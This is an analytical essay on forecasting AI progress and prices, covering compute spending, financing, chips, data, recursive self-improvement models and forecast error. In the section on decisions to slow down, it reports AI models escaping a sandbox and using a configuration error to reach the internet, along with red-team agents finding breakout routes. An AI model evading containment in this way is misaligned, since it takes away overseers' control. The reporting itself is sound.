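Even if every cause of progress is fragile, a trend with many causes might be hard to stop. Suppose five mechanisms each multiply performance per dollar by 1.4 a year, for a combined gain of about 5.4-fold. If each has a 30% chance of stalling in the next five years, and the stalls are independent, the chance that all five stall is 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400. A slowdown is much more likely. If two of the five stalled, the combined gain would fall to about 2.7-fold a year.

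Now suppose that all five mechanisms depend on growing computing budgets, and that the only threat to them is a 30% chance that budgets stop growing. Each mechanism is as likely to stall as before, but the chance that they all stall together is 30% instead of 1 in 400. Counting the mechanisms without knowing what they have in common can make the trend look safer than it is.

Several causes of progress in AI depend on computing power. Larger training runs, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all need more of it, as do the large models needed for distillation and many of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Some algorithmic gains also grow with scale. Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech project at MIT, estimated in Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026) that about 80% of the improvement in bigger models comes from more computing power. He compared this to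 going from a Model T to a Ferrari, which is a better car but costs much more. He gave the figure in an interview without explaining the calculation, so the exact share is uncertain.

Other causes are less closely linked. An engineer can write a better kernel for an existing chip even if nobody trains a larger model that year, and competition can cut a seller's margin without any technical advance. These mostly lower the price of abilities that models already have. The existence of many causes is therefore a better reason to expect cheaper AI at a fixed standard than to expect the best models to keep improving. A shared input can also help, since a surge of investment speeds up many of the causes at once.

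### The dispute among AI forecasters

Researchers who forecast AI disagree about how much to rely on past cases and how much on an account of causes. In reference class forecasting, which many people call the "outside view", a forecaster checks how similar cases turned out. Kokotajlo (2021) argues in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people now use the phrase for so many different methods that they should stop using it. He wants forecasters to say whether they mean a reference class, an analogy, an extrapolated trend, deference to experts or a guess.

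Evidence for one of these methods doesn't support the others. Studies of reference class forecasting, for example, don't show that a loose analogy works. Kokotajlo's essay, also published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, opens with someone claiming that forecasters must use the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AI takeoff, a rapid jump to very powerful AI. Kokotajlo replies that this is backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many takeoffs to study.

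A forecaster also has to choose the reference class. Someone who groups AI with computer chips and solar panels will expect prices to keep falling, while someone who groups new frontier models with nuclear plants and new drugs will expect costs to rise. Both have to explain what causes make the cases alike. Forecasts can differ widely even when people think they are using the same method. Before he knew much about AI, Erdil guessed that it would take about 200 years for economic growth to reach 30% a year. His colleague Matthew Barnett also used an outside view and expected it in the late twenty-first century.

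*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) attacks a different kind of forecast, one based on comparisons with biology. In her 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to build something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds. She used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computation such a system might need, then extended trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending. Yudkowsky begins his reply with an imaginary 1988 conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had projected strong AI for about 2010.

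Yudkowsky objects that the brain's use of computation doesn't determine how much an AI system will need, because engineers may build it in a completely different way. Cotra's forecast could be right about the future price of chips and still get the date wrong if nothing connects that price to the arrival of AGI. Yudkowsky does think it is a safe bet that AGI will come eventually, since brains show that the problem has a solution and people keep working on it, but he doubts that anyone can predict when. Some of Cotra's defenders replied that her estimate was still useful as a rough upper limit on how long AGI would take.

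Cotra's report has a mixed record. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that it was right about the power of scaling, and that most of the assumptions her contemporaries disputed have held up. But its main forecast, centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. A forecaster can identify the right causes and still be decades off because they got the rates wrong, so a forecast based on causes isn't automatically more accurate than one based on a trend.

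John Wentworth makes a more practical case for studying causes. He compares building a "gears-level" model, one that describes how the parts of a system work, to making an investment. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* gives the example of a maze. Someone who has to solve it once can just search for a path, but anyone who has to solve it repeatedly, with different starting points and exits, does better to study how the walls connect and reuse that knowledge. Relying on a trend is like the single search, because it takes little effort but may be useless after conditions change.

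mr-hire, in *When Gears Go Wrong*, mostly agrees with Wentworth but asks whether the investment is always worth making. For AI prices it is expensive, and even careful estimates of how much algorithms contributed remain uncertain. Someone who needs a forecast only for the next few months may get little from that work.

### When it is safe not to know the cause

A company that sets its AI budget once a year can reasonably extend the recent price trend without knowing what drives it. The forecast covers a shorter period than the past data, and the conditions behind the trend will usually change little in a year. If prices fall more slowly than expected, the company can use a cheaper model or revise its budget. It should still check that the trend applies to the kind of model it buys.

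The cause of the past fall in AI prices matters much more to a company about to sign a ten-year data centre contract. Ten years is over three times as long as the record of AI prices, and the company can't easily get out of the contract if the trend ends. It needs to know how much of the fall came from one-time savings, and whether the rest depended on spending that can't keep growing at the same rate. The cause also matters for a shorter forecast when a known limit is close or an important input has already changed. For example, a sudden shortage of chips makes last year's trend a poor guide even to next year.

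The length of a forecast matters so much because small differences in a yearly rate compound. If the price of a given level of AI keeps falling 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents next year, which is believable. After ten years, it would cost less than a hundred-billionth of a dollar. Whether that is possible depends on how much energy and hardware the job needs, which we can't determine from three years of prices.

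## Can the causes of improvement keep operating?

Developers have made the best AI models more capable mainly by using more money, chips, electricity, data and researchers. Several of these inputs have grown two- to fourfold a year, and none can keep growing that fast for long. Money and chips could probably support close to the recent pace for another two or three years. If the pace continued after that, a single company's computing bill would take up a noticeable share of the world economy. Lenders, governments and the developers themselves could slow the pace sooner. The main reason to expect rapid progress anyway is that AI might take over enough of the research to make up for slower growth in the other inputs.

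### Investment

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The table projects both companies' spending from these 2026 figures at those growth rates.

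| Years from now | Anthropic, fourfold a year | OpenAI, threefold a year | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 billion | $50 billion | $90 billion |
| 1 | $160 billion | $150 billion | $310 billion |
| 2 | $640 billion | $450 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| 3 | $2.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $3.9 trillion |
| 4 | $10.2 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $14.3 trillion |

Clawdbytes (2026), summarizing an Epoch AI article, puts the whole industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, or nearly 1% of world output and 3% of American output. By the same measure, Anthropic's spending in the third year would be 2% to 2.5% of today's world output. A year later, the two companies together would spend more than 10% of it.

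If Anthropic could spend half its revenue on computing, it would need about $5 trillion a year from customers to pay the third year's bill. That is close to a tenth of the world's wages, if wages make up about half of world output, and AI would have to do work worth at least that much. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026 and would have to grow more than fourfold a year to get there. It has grown faster than that before. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that revenue had grown tenfold a year since it reached $1 billion, slowing to sevenfold after July 2025, but warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger.

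Lenders can pay for chips before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which gains when customers install more TPUs, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last.

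Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing, which seems right for the next year or two. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing this way by the end of 2028, which would cost up to about $700 billion at the first deal's price. But the third-year bill in the table is several times larger, for one company in one year. The guarantees could also fail when lenders most need them. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might miss payments just as the chips lost resale value and Broadcom lost sales.

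Borrowing was already getting more expensive by late November, when Phillips also reported a sharp fall in AI-related shares that year. Higher interest rates raise the cost of chips less than the cost of buildings, because companies repay loans for chips sooner. Repaying $34.5 billion in five equal yearly instalments costs $8.1 billion a year at 5.75% and $8.8 billion at 8.5%, or about 8% more. For a building repaid over twenty years, the same rise in rates adds about 24% to the yearly payment. The larger risk for chips is that investors stop lending.

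If spending stopped growing, developers would still get more computation each year for the same money, because chips keep improving. But Rahman estimates this gain at 30% a year, so computation would grow far more slowly than it does now.

### Chips and electric power

The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, so a company whose computing grows fourfold is taking a larger share of it. It can do that for a while because, as Epoch AI notes, most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier models. For example, Clawdbytes reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic much more computing without requiring any additional chips.

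Anthropic clearly can't keep outgrowing its suppliers for long. Clawdbytes reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is rising by about 70% a year. If the whole industry's spending rose at that rate from $1 trillion and Anthropic's bill kept quadrupling, the bill would exceed the industry's entire capital spending in a little under four years. The comparison is rough because rent and construction are different kinds of cost. For the industry itself to quadruple computing every year, its capital spending would have to more than double each year, according to Clawdbytes.

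Manufacturers can sometimes expand quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because the company moved to more powerful chips. But supply has lagged behind demand. In April, *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that the nearly $700 billion of capital spending planned for the year wouldn't buy enough computing for everyone who wanted it.

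Growth in the computation used for a single training run may slow before growth in the supply of chips does. On an Epoch AI podcast recorded in 2025, Yafah Edelman, the group's head of data, said that this computation had been growing about fivefold a year, partly because developers were letting runs last longer. Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, and a very long run delays the finished product. Edelman estimated that without longer runs, computation would grow 2.5- to 3-fold a year. Developers could keep up the faster pace for a couple of years by using whole data centres for one run, but she didn't expect them to.

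The chips also need electricity. In the Anthropic deals, the chips and building for a gigawatt of computing cost roughly $10 billion a year, if the borrowers repay the debt evenly over the five-year chip lease and a ten-year building lease. At that price, $2.6 trillion a year would pay for about 250 gigawatts of computing, which would need the output of about 250 large nuclear reactors.

Money alone can't provide this power quickly. Epoch AI points out that a data centre site is valuable because it already has a large grid connection, permits and a builder ready to start. Anthropic's partners are therefore working with several developers at five sites totalling 1.4 gigawatts, instead of waiting for one developer to build everything.

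### Data and researchers

Training with more computation usually requires more data. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the computation requires twice the text. If computation grew fourfold every year, developers would need 32 times as much text after five years. People don't write twice as much every year, so developers have to get more out of existing text or find other material.

Researchers disagree about how serious this limit is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, a shortage of good data would slow that apparent progress too. The paper also cites work by Ho and colleagues suggesting that better algorithms mostly let a model learn more from the same data, so data need not become a bottleneck.

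Developers can get more of some kinds of data more easily than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a gain only once, while the supply of practice problems for reinforcement learning may be easier to expand, and AI could help write them. A data shortage would probably slow progress less in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, than in skills that need human judgment. Developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how close the limit is.

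Research staff at the leading companies have also grown quickly, with estimates ranging from about twofold to threefold a year since 2022. If its staff grew 2.3-fold a year, a company with 1,000 researchers would have 64,000 after five years, far more than the field could supply for several companies at once. If ideas for improving AI also get harder to find, as they did for chips, the companies will need growing research effort just to keep up the present pace, and some of that effort will have to come from machines.

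### How much slower growth in computation would matter

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how far a slowdown would delay AI's ability to do long tasks. It assumes that a model's time horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. It also assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computation, and that extra researchers, human or AI, can't make up for a lack of chips. Training and experiments are each assumed to keep a constant share of a company's computing.

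Both time horizons and computing budgets grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, it follows that

future growth of horizon = past growth of horizon × (future growth of computation ÷ past growth of computation)

with all the growth rates in logs. Suppose that computation grew fourfold a year in the past while time horizons doubled every seven months. If computation now only doubles each year, its growth rate in logs is half as high, and time horizons double every 14 months. Over four years they grow about 11-fold instead of 116-fold.

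Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2033, instead of by 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate on such tasks would be delayed by seven years. This delay is longer because AI would reach 80% later, so more of the remaining progress would fall in the slow period.

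To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which small and large versions use the same methods but different amounts of computation. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single relationship between computation and time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families, but the gains levelled off somewhat at the top. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, and week-long tasks, for example, would come seven years late instead of two.

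The historical record supports the model less than it seems to. When computation and time horizons both grow steadily, we can't tell from the data whether one depends on the other. The same problem makes Wright's law and Moore's law hard to tell apart. The faster growth of time horizons since 2024 also suggests that new methods can change how much a given amount of computation achieves. The projected dates are therefore weak forecasts, but they show how much delay a modest slowdown could cause over several years.

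### Decisions to slow down

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

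Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry should coordinate on the pace of progress. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but by mid-November Epoch AI had published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

These decisions are evidence against the idea that progress is inevitable, because the companies had the chips and money to continue and chose to stop. They didn't stop for long, though. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If time horizons double every 131 days, an 11-day delay leaves them about 6% shorter than they would have been. The effect could be smaller if OpenAI spent the pause on work it would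 have needed to do later anyway.

OpenAI said it restarted because it had fixed the problems. It had told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found ways to reach the live internet. The company says it then closed those routes. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, and said they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

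Commercial pressure also makes a long pause expensive. Anthropic owes rent on its leased chips for five years whether or not it trains anything on them, and lenders expect its revenue to grow. A company that stops alone gives its rivals time to get ahead. A long pause would probably need an agreement between companies, or a government that could enforce one.

Local opposition can slow progress even if developers don't choose to slow down. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that companies had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. Phillips reports that regulatory resistance to AI construction became an issue in the November elections. The cancellations are small compared with capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year, and builders can move some projects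 elsewhere. But if communities block the sites that already have power, the delay could last years.

### Could AI research sustain itself?

A shortage of chips and researchers would matter less if AI could improve AI. Better models would do more research, which would produce still better models. In the strongest form of this, which economists call a self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps speeding up even if the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. But discoveries get harder, so progress slows unless each round of research adds more to research capacity than the next round needs.

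Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough at the same time. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency means how much research AI produces on those tasks with the same computing power.

Progress eventually slows if AI improves only in efficiency or only in the range of tasks it can do. Suppose AI does half the steps in a research project and becomes so efficient that those steps take no time. The project still takes half as long as before, because people have to do the rest. If instead AI learns to do almost every step but gets no more efficient, a company whose chips can run 1,000 AI researchers still has only 1,000, and has to spread them over more tasks.

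Tadepalli measures each kind of improvement by its return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A return above 1 is enough for acceleration, provided the other one is also above 1. The return on efficiency is

growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both growth rates are in logs. They mean that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold.

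The return on capability takes more steps to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate what share of those tasks AI can do. The table lists the inputs.

| Input | Value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in time horizon | 1.93 | Time horizons double every 131 days |
| Share due to software | 0.46 | The rest comes from more computation, which the model holds fixed |
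| Spread of task lengths | 1.31 | Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do |
| Ease of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | At 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | About 2.4-fold a year |

The product of the first three values is the rate at which the human share of the work shrinks, about 1.16 a year in logs. Tadepalli divides this by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86, because a shrinking human share helps more when other tasks can partly substitute for the remaining ones. The result is 3.45 with unrounded inputs.

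Both returns are above 1, but the return on efficiency is only slightly above it. The inputs are also uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Capability was sufficient but efficiency wasn't in 37%, the reverse was true in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates.

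The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an acceleration, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli based the efficiency figure mainly on the 3.2-fold yearly gain in algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the prices of open-weight models, and combined it with three estimates from training. The 3.2-fold figure on its own would give a return of about 1.35. If better chips account for more of the fall in prices and algorithms improve only 1.8-fold a year, the return drops to about 0.7. Whether the model predicts an acceleration therefore depends largely on the disputed question of why tokens got cheaper.

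The capability figure also has weaknesses. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, whereas METR's results are much more mixed. The spread of task lengths comes from 96 METR test tasks, which may not resemble the work inside an AI company. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. On the other hand, it may understate progress, because it counts better-than-human research judgment only as higher efficiency on the same tasks.

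Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback between more capable AI and better algorithms is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort grows with more capable AI, and how much capability grows with better algorithms. The product would have to exceed 1. They estimate the first quantity at 1, so tripling research effort triples algorithmic efficiency. For the third, they find that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain the feedback, those seven points would have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

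Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clearly measurable effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. Reaching 15% a point would take roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

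The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. Tadepalli asks whether acceleration would eventually follow if recent rates of improvement continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now. The loop may be too weak today but strong enough later, and there are signs that it is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that by April 2026 its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

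They also measure research effort differently. Tadepalli counts only staff, whose numbers grow about 2.4-fold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues include the computing used for experiments and estimate that effort grows threefold a year. Using the threefold figure would lower Tadepalli's estimate of the return on efficiency to about 0.84, below the threshold.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up research, but it can't keep progress accelerating without more chips or people. A loop above the threshold may also produce only a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that runs at half its maximum possible speed, so even perfect AI engineers could only double its speed. A bottleneck that AI can't improve would have the same effect.

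Some improvements, such as the transformer, also help only when developers use more computation. If AI discovers more improvements of this kind, capability will stop rising once the available chips can't provide enough computation to use them. Time is another constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that runaway growth requires the time each loop takes to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always takes at least three months, developers can complete the loop at most four times a year, however good their AI researchers are, though progress could still be faster than exponential.

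Both calculations leave out money. Better AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) finds that this economic loop reinforces the research loop, so together they could produce an acceleration that neither would produce alone. But the economic loop is slower because it requires building data centres and connecting them to the grid, which investors and local governments can stop.

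## What evidence would support a forecast of further improvement?

Nobody can check the claim that AI will keep getting cheaper and better, because it includes no quantity or date. To make a forecast that others can rely on, a forecaster has to state what will change, by how much and by when. The forecaster should show that the method has predicted results that weren't used to build it. They should also break the expected improvement into causes, estimate how much each can still contribute, and state in advance what would invalidate the forecast. The error bars should be wider for later dates.

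### A quantity and a date

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts that the 90% horizon on the same tasks will be more like hours or days. This forecast is unusually precise. Without the date, the success rate and the kind of task, readers could take it as either very bold or cautious.

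A trend in programming is weak evidence about work that depends on judgment. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports fast progress but also growing difficulty in measuring it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the gains were weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

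A forecast also has to specify which version of a measure it uses. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the time horizons of seven AI systems on METR's old and new sets of tasks. A tenfold difference between two systems on the old set corresponded to about a 16-fold difference on the new one, with a 95% interval from 10 to 25. A forecaster who switches from the old set to the new one partway through can therefore see a faster trend even if the AI systems are improving at the same pace.

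Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons don't always mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but they note that 29% of the tasks lack a valid measured human time, so METR used an expert's estimate.

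A price forecast has to specify the benchmark, the score, and whether the price accounts for the number of tokens used. Measurements of past price declines range from 40% a year to 900-fold a year depending on such choices, so almost any result could seem to confirm a vague forecast.

### Testing a method on the past

A line fitted to past prices will match those prices well, which is no evidence that it can predict new ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore tested a simple method on data it hadn't seen. They describe the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

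log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + noise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative when the cost falls. The noise is a random shock of typical size K. For solar panels, μ was −0.10 and K was 0.15, so the price fell about 10% in an average year but often fell much more or rose slightly.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond average the recent yearly changes and continue at that rate from the latest price. Shocks are therefore permanent in this model. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the next forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't include a return to the old trend line.

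Like Nagy and colleagues, they forecast costs for years that had already passed, each time using only six years of costs and looking up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with distance into the future about as fast as the model predicts. The forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but over longer periods costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast. Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, up to 17 years of costs, the longest record the researchers could test properly.

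*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. That is true of any single forecast. But some of the trends in Farmer and Lafond's data did break, and their measured forecast errors include those breaks. Their method can therefore give error bars that reflect how far off forecasts have been when trends broke in the past.

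The test benefits from some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. One of these, nuclear power, had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1975 couldn't have known which technologies to leave out, so the true errors for a new technology are probably larger.

### How errors grow

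Farmer and Lafond also derived a formula for the size of the errors. If *h* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record, then

expected squared error = K² × (*h* + *h*² ÷ *m*) × (*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3)

where the error is in logs. The *h* inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The *h*² ÷ *m* comes from errors in the estimated drift, which matter more the further the forecaster extends the line. The final fraction allows for the fact that K is also an estimate.

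The table shows the typical error as a multiple of K, leaving out the final fraction.

| Yearly changes in the record | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.7 |

A short record adds little error to a one-year forecast but nearly doubles the error of a ten-year one. Actual squared errors were about twice what this formula gives, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond adjusted their model for this. Even with 33 yearly changes to work from, they gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

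Epoch AI's measurements of AI prices cover about three years, so *m* is 3. The last part of the formula then divides by zero, and the expected squared error is infinite. Three yearly changes are too few to estimate how much the rate varies from year to year.

Quarterly prices would let a forecaster estimate the noise, because with 12 quarterly changes the final fraction drops to about 1.2. But they wouldn't improve the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last prices in the record. Improving that estimate requires more years of data.

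Until then, an estimate of K has to come from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improved, the less steady its progress was:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly fall in log cost

A tenfold annual fall in price is a fall of 2.30 in natural logs, which gives a K of about 1.77. The typical error three years ahead is then about 4.3 in logs, or a factor of 76. The central forecast is a 1,000-fold fall, but the range with a two-thirds chance of containing the actual fall runs from 13-fold to 76,000-fold.

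That range may be much too wide, because it stretches the relationship far beyond the data. The log cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the study, fell by only 0.84 a year. If AI prices are much steadier and K is 0.5, the range narrows to between 290-fold and 3,400-fold. But AI prices haven't looked very steady so far. Half the fall in Zhu's market-wide index came in two months of 2025.

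### A three-year price forecast, made two ways

Suppose a company pays $1,000 a month for a fixed job and wants to forecast its cost in three years. It could assume that the price will keep falling tenfold a year, or it could multiply the yearly gains estimated earlier for chips (about 1.3-fold) and algorithms (about threefold). The last row of the table assumes that researchers find savings only half as large.

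| Forecast | Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 10-fold | $100 | $1 | 1,000-fold |
| Chips 1.3, algorithms 3 | 3.9-fold | $256 | $17 | 59-fold |
| Chips 1.3, algorithms 1.5 | 1.95-fold | $513 | $135 | 7-fold |

The first two forecasts differ by a factor of 17, and anyone who predicts a 1,000-fold fall has to explain that difference. If it came entirely from thinner profit margins, sellers would need to start with a margin of about 94% and give all of it up. It could also come from faster algorithmic progress, but the forecaster should give a reason to expect that.

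The forecast remains imprecise even when broken into causes. The threefold figure for algorithms comes from open-weight prices, which fell 4.6-fold a year on science questions in Gundlach and colleagues' data, with a 90% interval of 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold. Over three years, 4.6-fold a year compounds to 97-fold, somewhat more than the table's 59-fold because the table uses rounder, lower rates. The interval compounds to between 11-fold and 900-fold, a range almost as wide as the trend forecast's.

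That interval covers only uncertainty about the past rate, not a change in the rate, which is why the 7-fold fall in the last row lies outside it. To account for a change, a forecaster has to estimate how much more each cause can contribute. For example, sellers have already gained much of the saving from low-precision numbers, so a forecast that threefold gains will continue depends on other methods replacing it.

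Several observations would help to tell the three forecasts apart:

- **The cost of the same job a year from now.** The predictions of $100, $256 and $513 are far enough apart to distinguish, provided that the same people measure the cost in the same way both times.
- **Open-weight prices.** Independent hosts have little margin to give up. If their prices also fall tenfold a year, competition can't be the main reason for the trend.
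- **Chip time on an old chip.** A tester could take the most efficient model that reaches a fixed score each year and run it on the same 2026 chip. Threefold algorithmic progress would cut the time needed to a third, while 1.5-fold progress would cut it only to two-thirds.
- **Chip rents.** If rents rise, the price of the job could fall slowly even though algorithms are improving as fast as before.
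- **Gross margins.** Newsroom America notes that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public. Its accounts may now help outsiders see how much of a price cut came from its margin.

The forecaster should also decide beforehand which of these observations would void the forecast. The 59-fold forecast, for example, could reasonably be void if chip rents double and stay that high. The forecaster would then have to recalculate, and couldn't count a later fall in price as a success for the original forecast.

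If a forecast depends on a condition, the condition needs a number so that readers can test the forecast. *METR Time Horizons*, the forum post from early 2026, gave a slowdown as its best guess but added that progress could speed up instead if AI made research faster. Readers can check the best guess against what happens, but not the whole account, because it allows for both outcomes without saying how much help from AI would be enough to cancel the slowdown.

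### How recent AI forecasts turned out

In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* made a simple extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which was released in December 2024 and had a time horizon of 39 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks of that length half the time. Horizons had been doubling every 218 days. If that continued, AI would have a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1, in autumn 2029.

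Extending the same line to February 2026 gives a longest horizon of about two and a half hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours that month, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end was about twice the extrapolated figure. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference.

The METR researchers warned that a long-range forecast depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If o1's true horizon were half as long as measured, AI would become able to do month-long tasks one doubling, or about seven months, later. If horizons doubled every four months instead of every seven, it would happen about two years earlier. The researchers expected limits on computing to slow progress somewhat and AI's help with research to speed it up.

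An individual forecast from January 2026 became outdated even sooner. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes a METR employee's prediction of a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, but the employee predicted more because recent progress seemed faster. After the Opus 4.6 result a month later, the employee considered 24 hours far too low and guessed more than 100.

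The author had abandoned the forecast, but no model had yet been measured at 24 hours. METR's tasks were already too easy to measure long horizons well. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, but only four of them reliably. The author also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful, because people can split a month-long project into smaller pieces in a way they can't split an hour of debugging. An agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects without a comparable gain in ability.

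In a larger test, the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. The table gives their median answers, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The starting scores include o3's results, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

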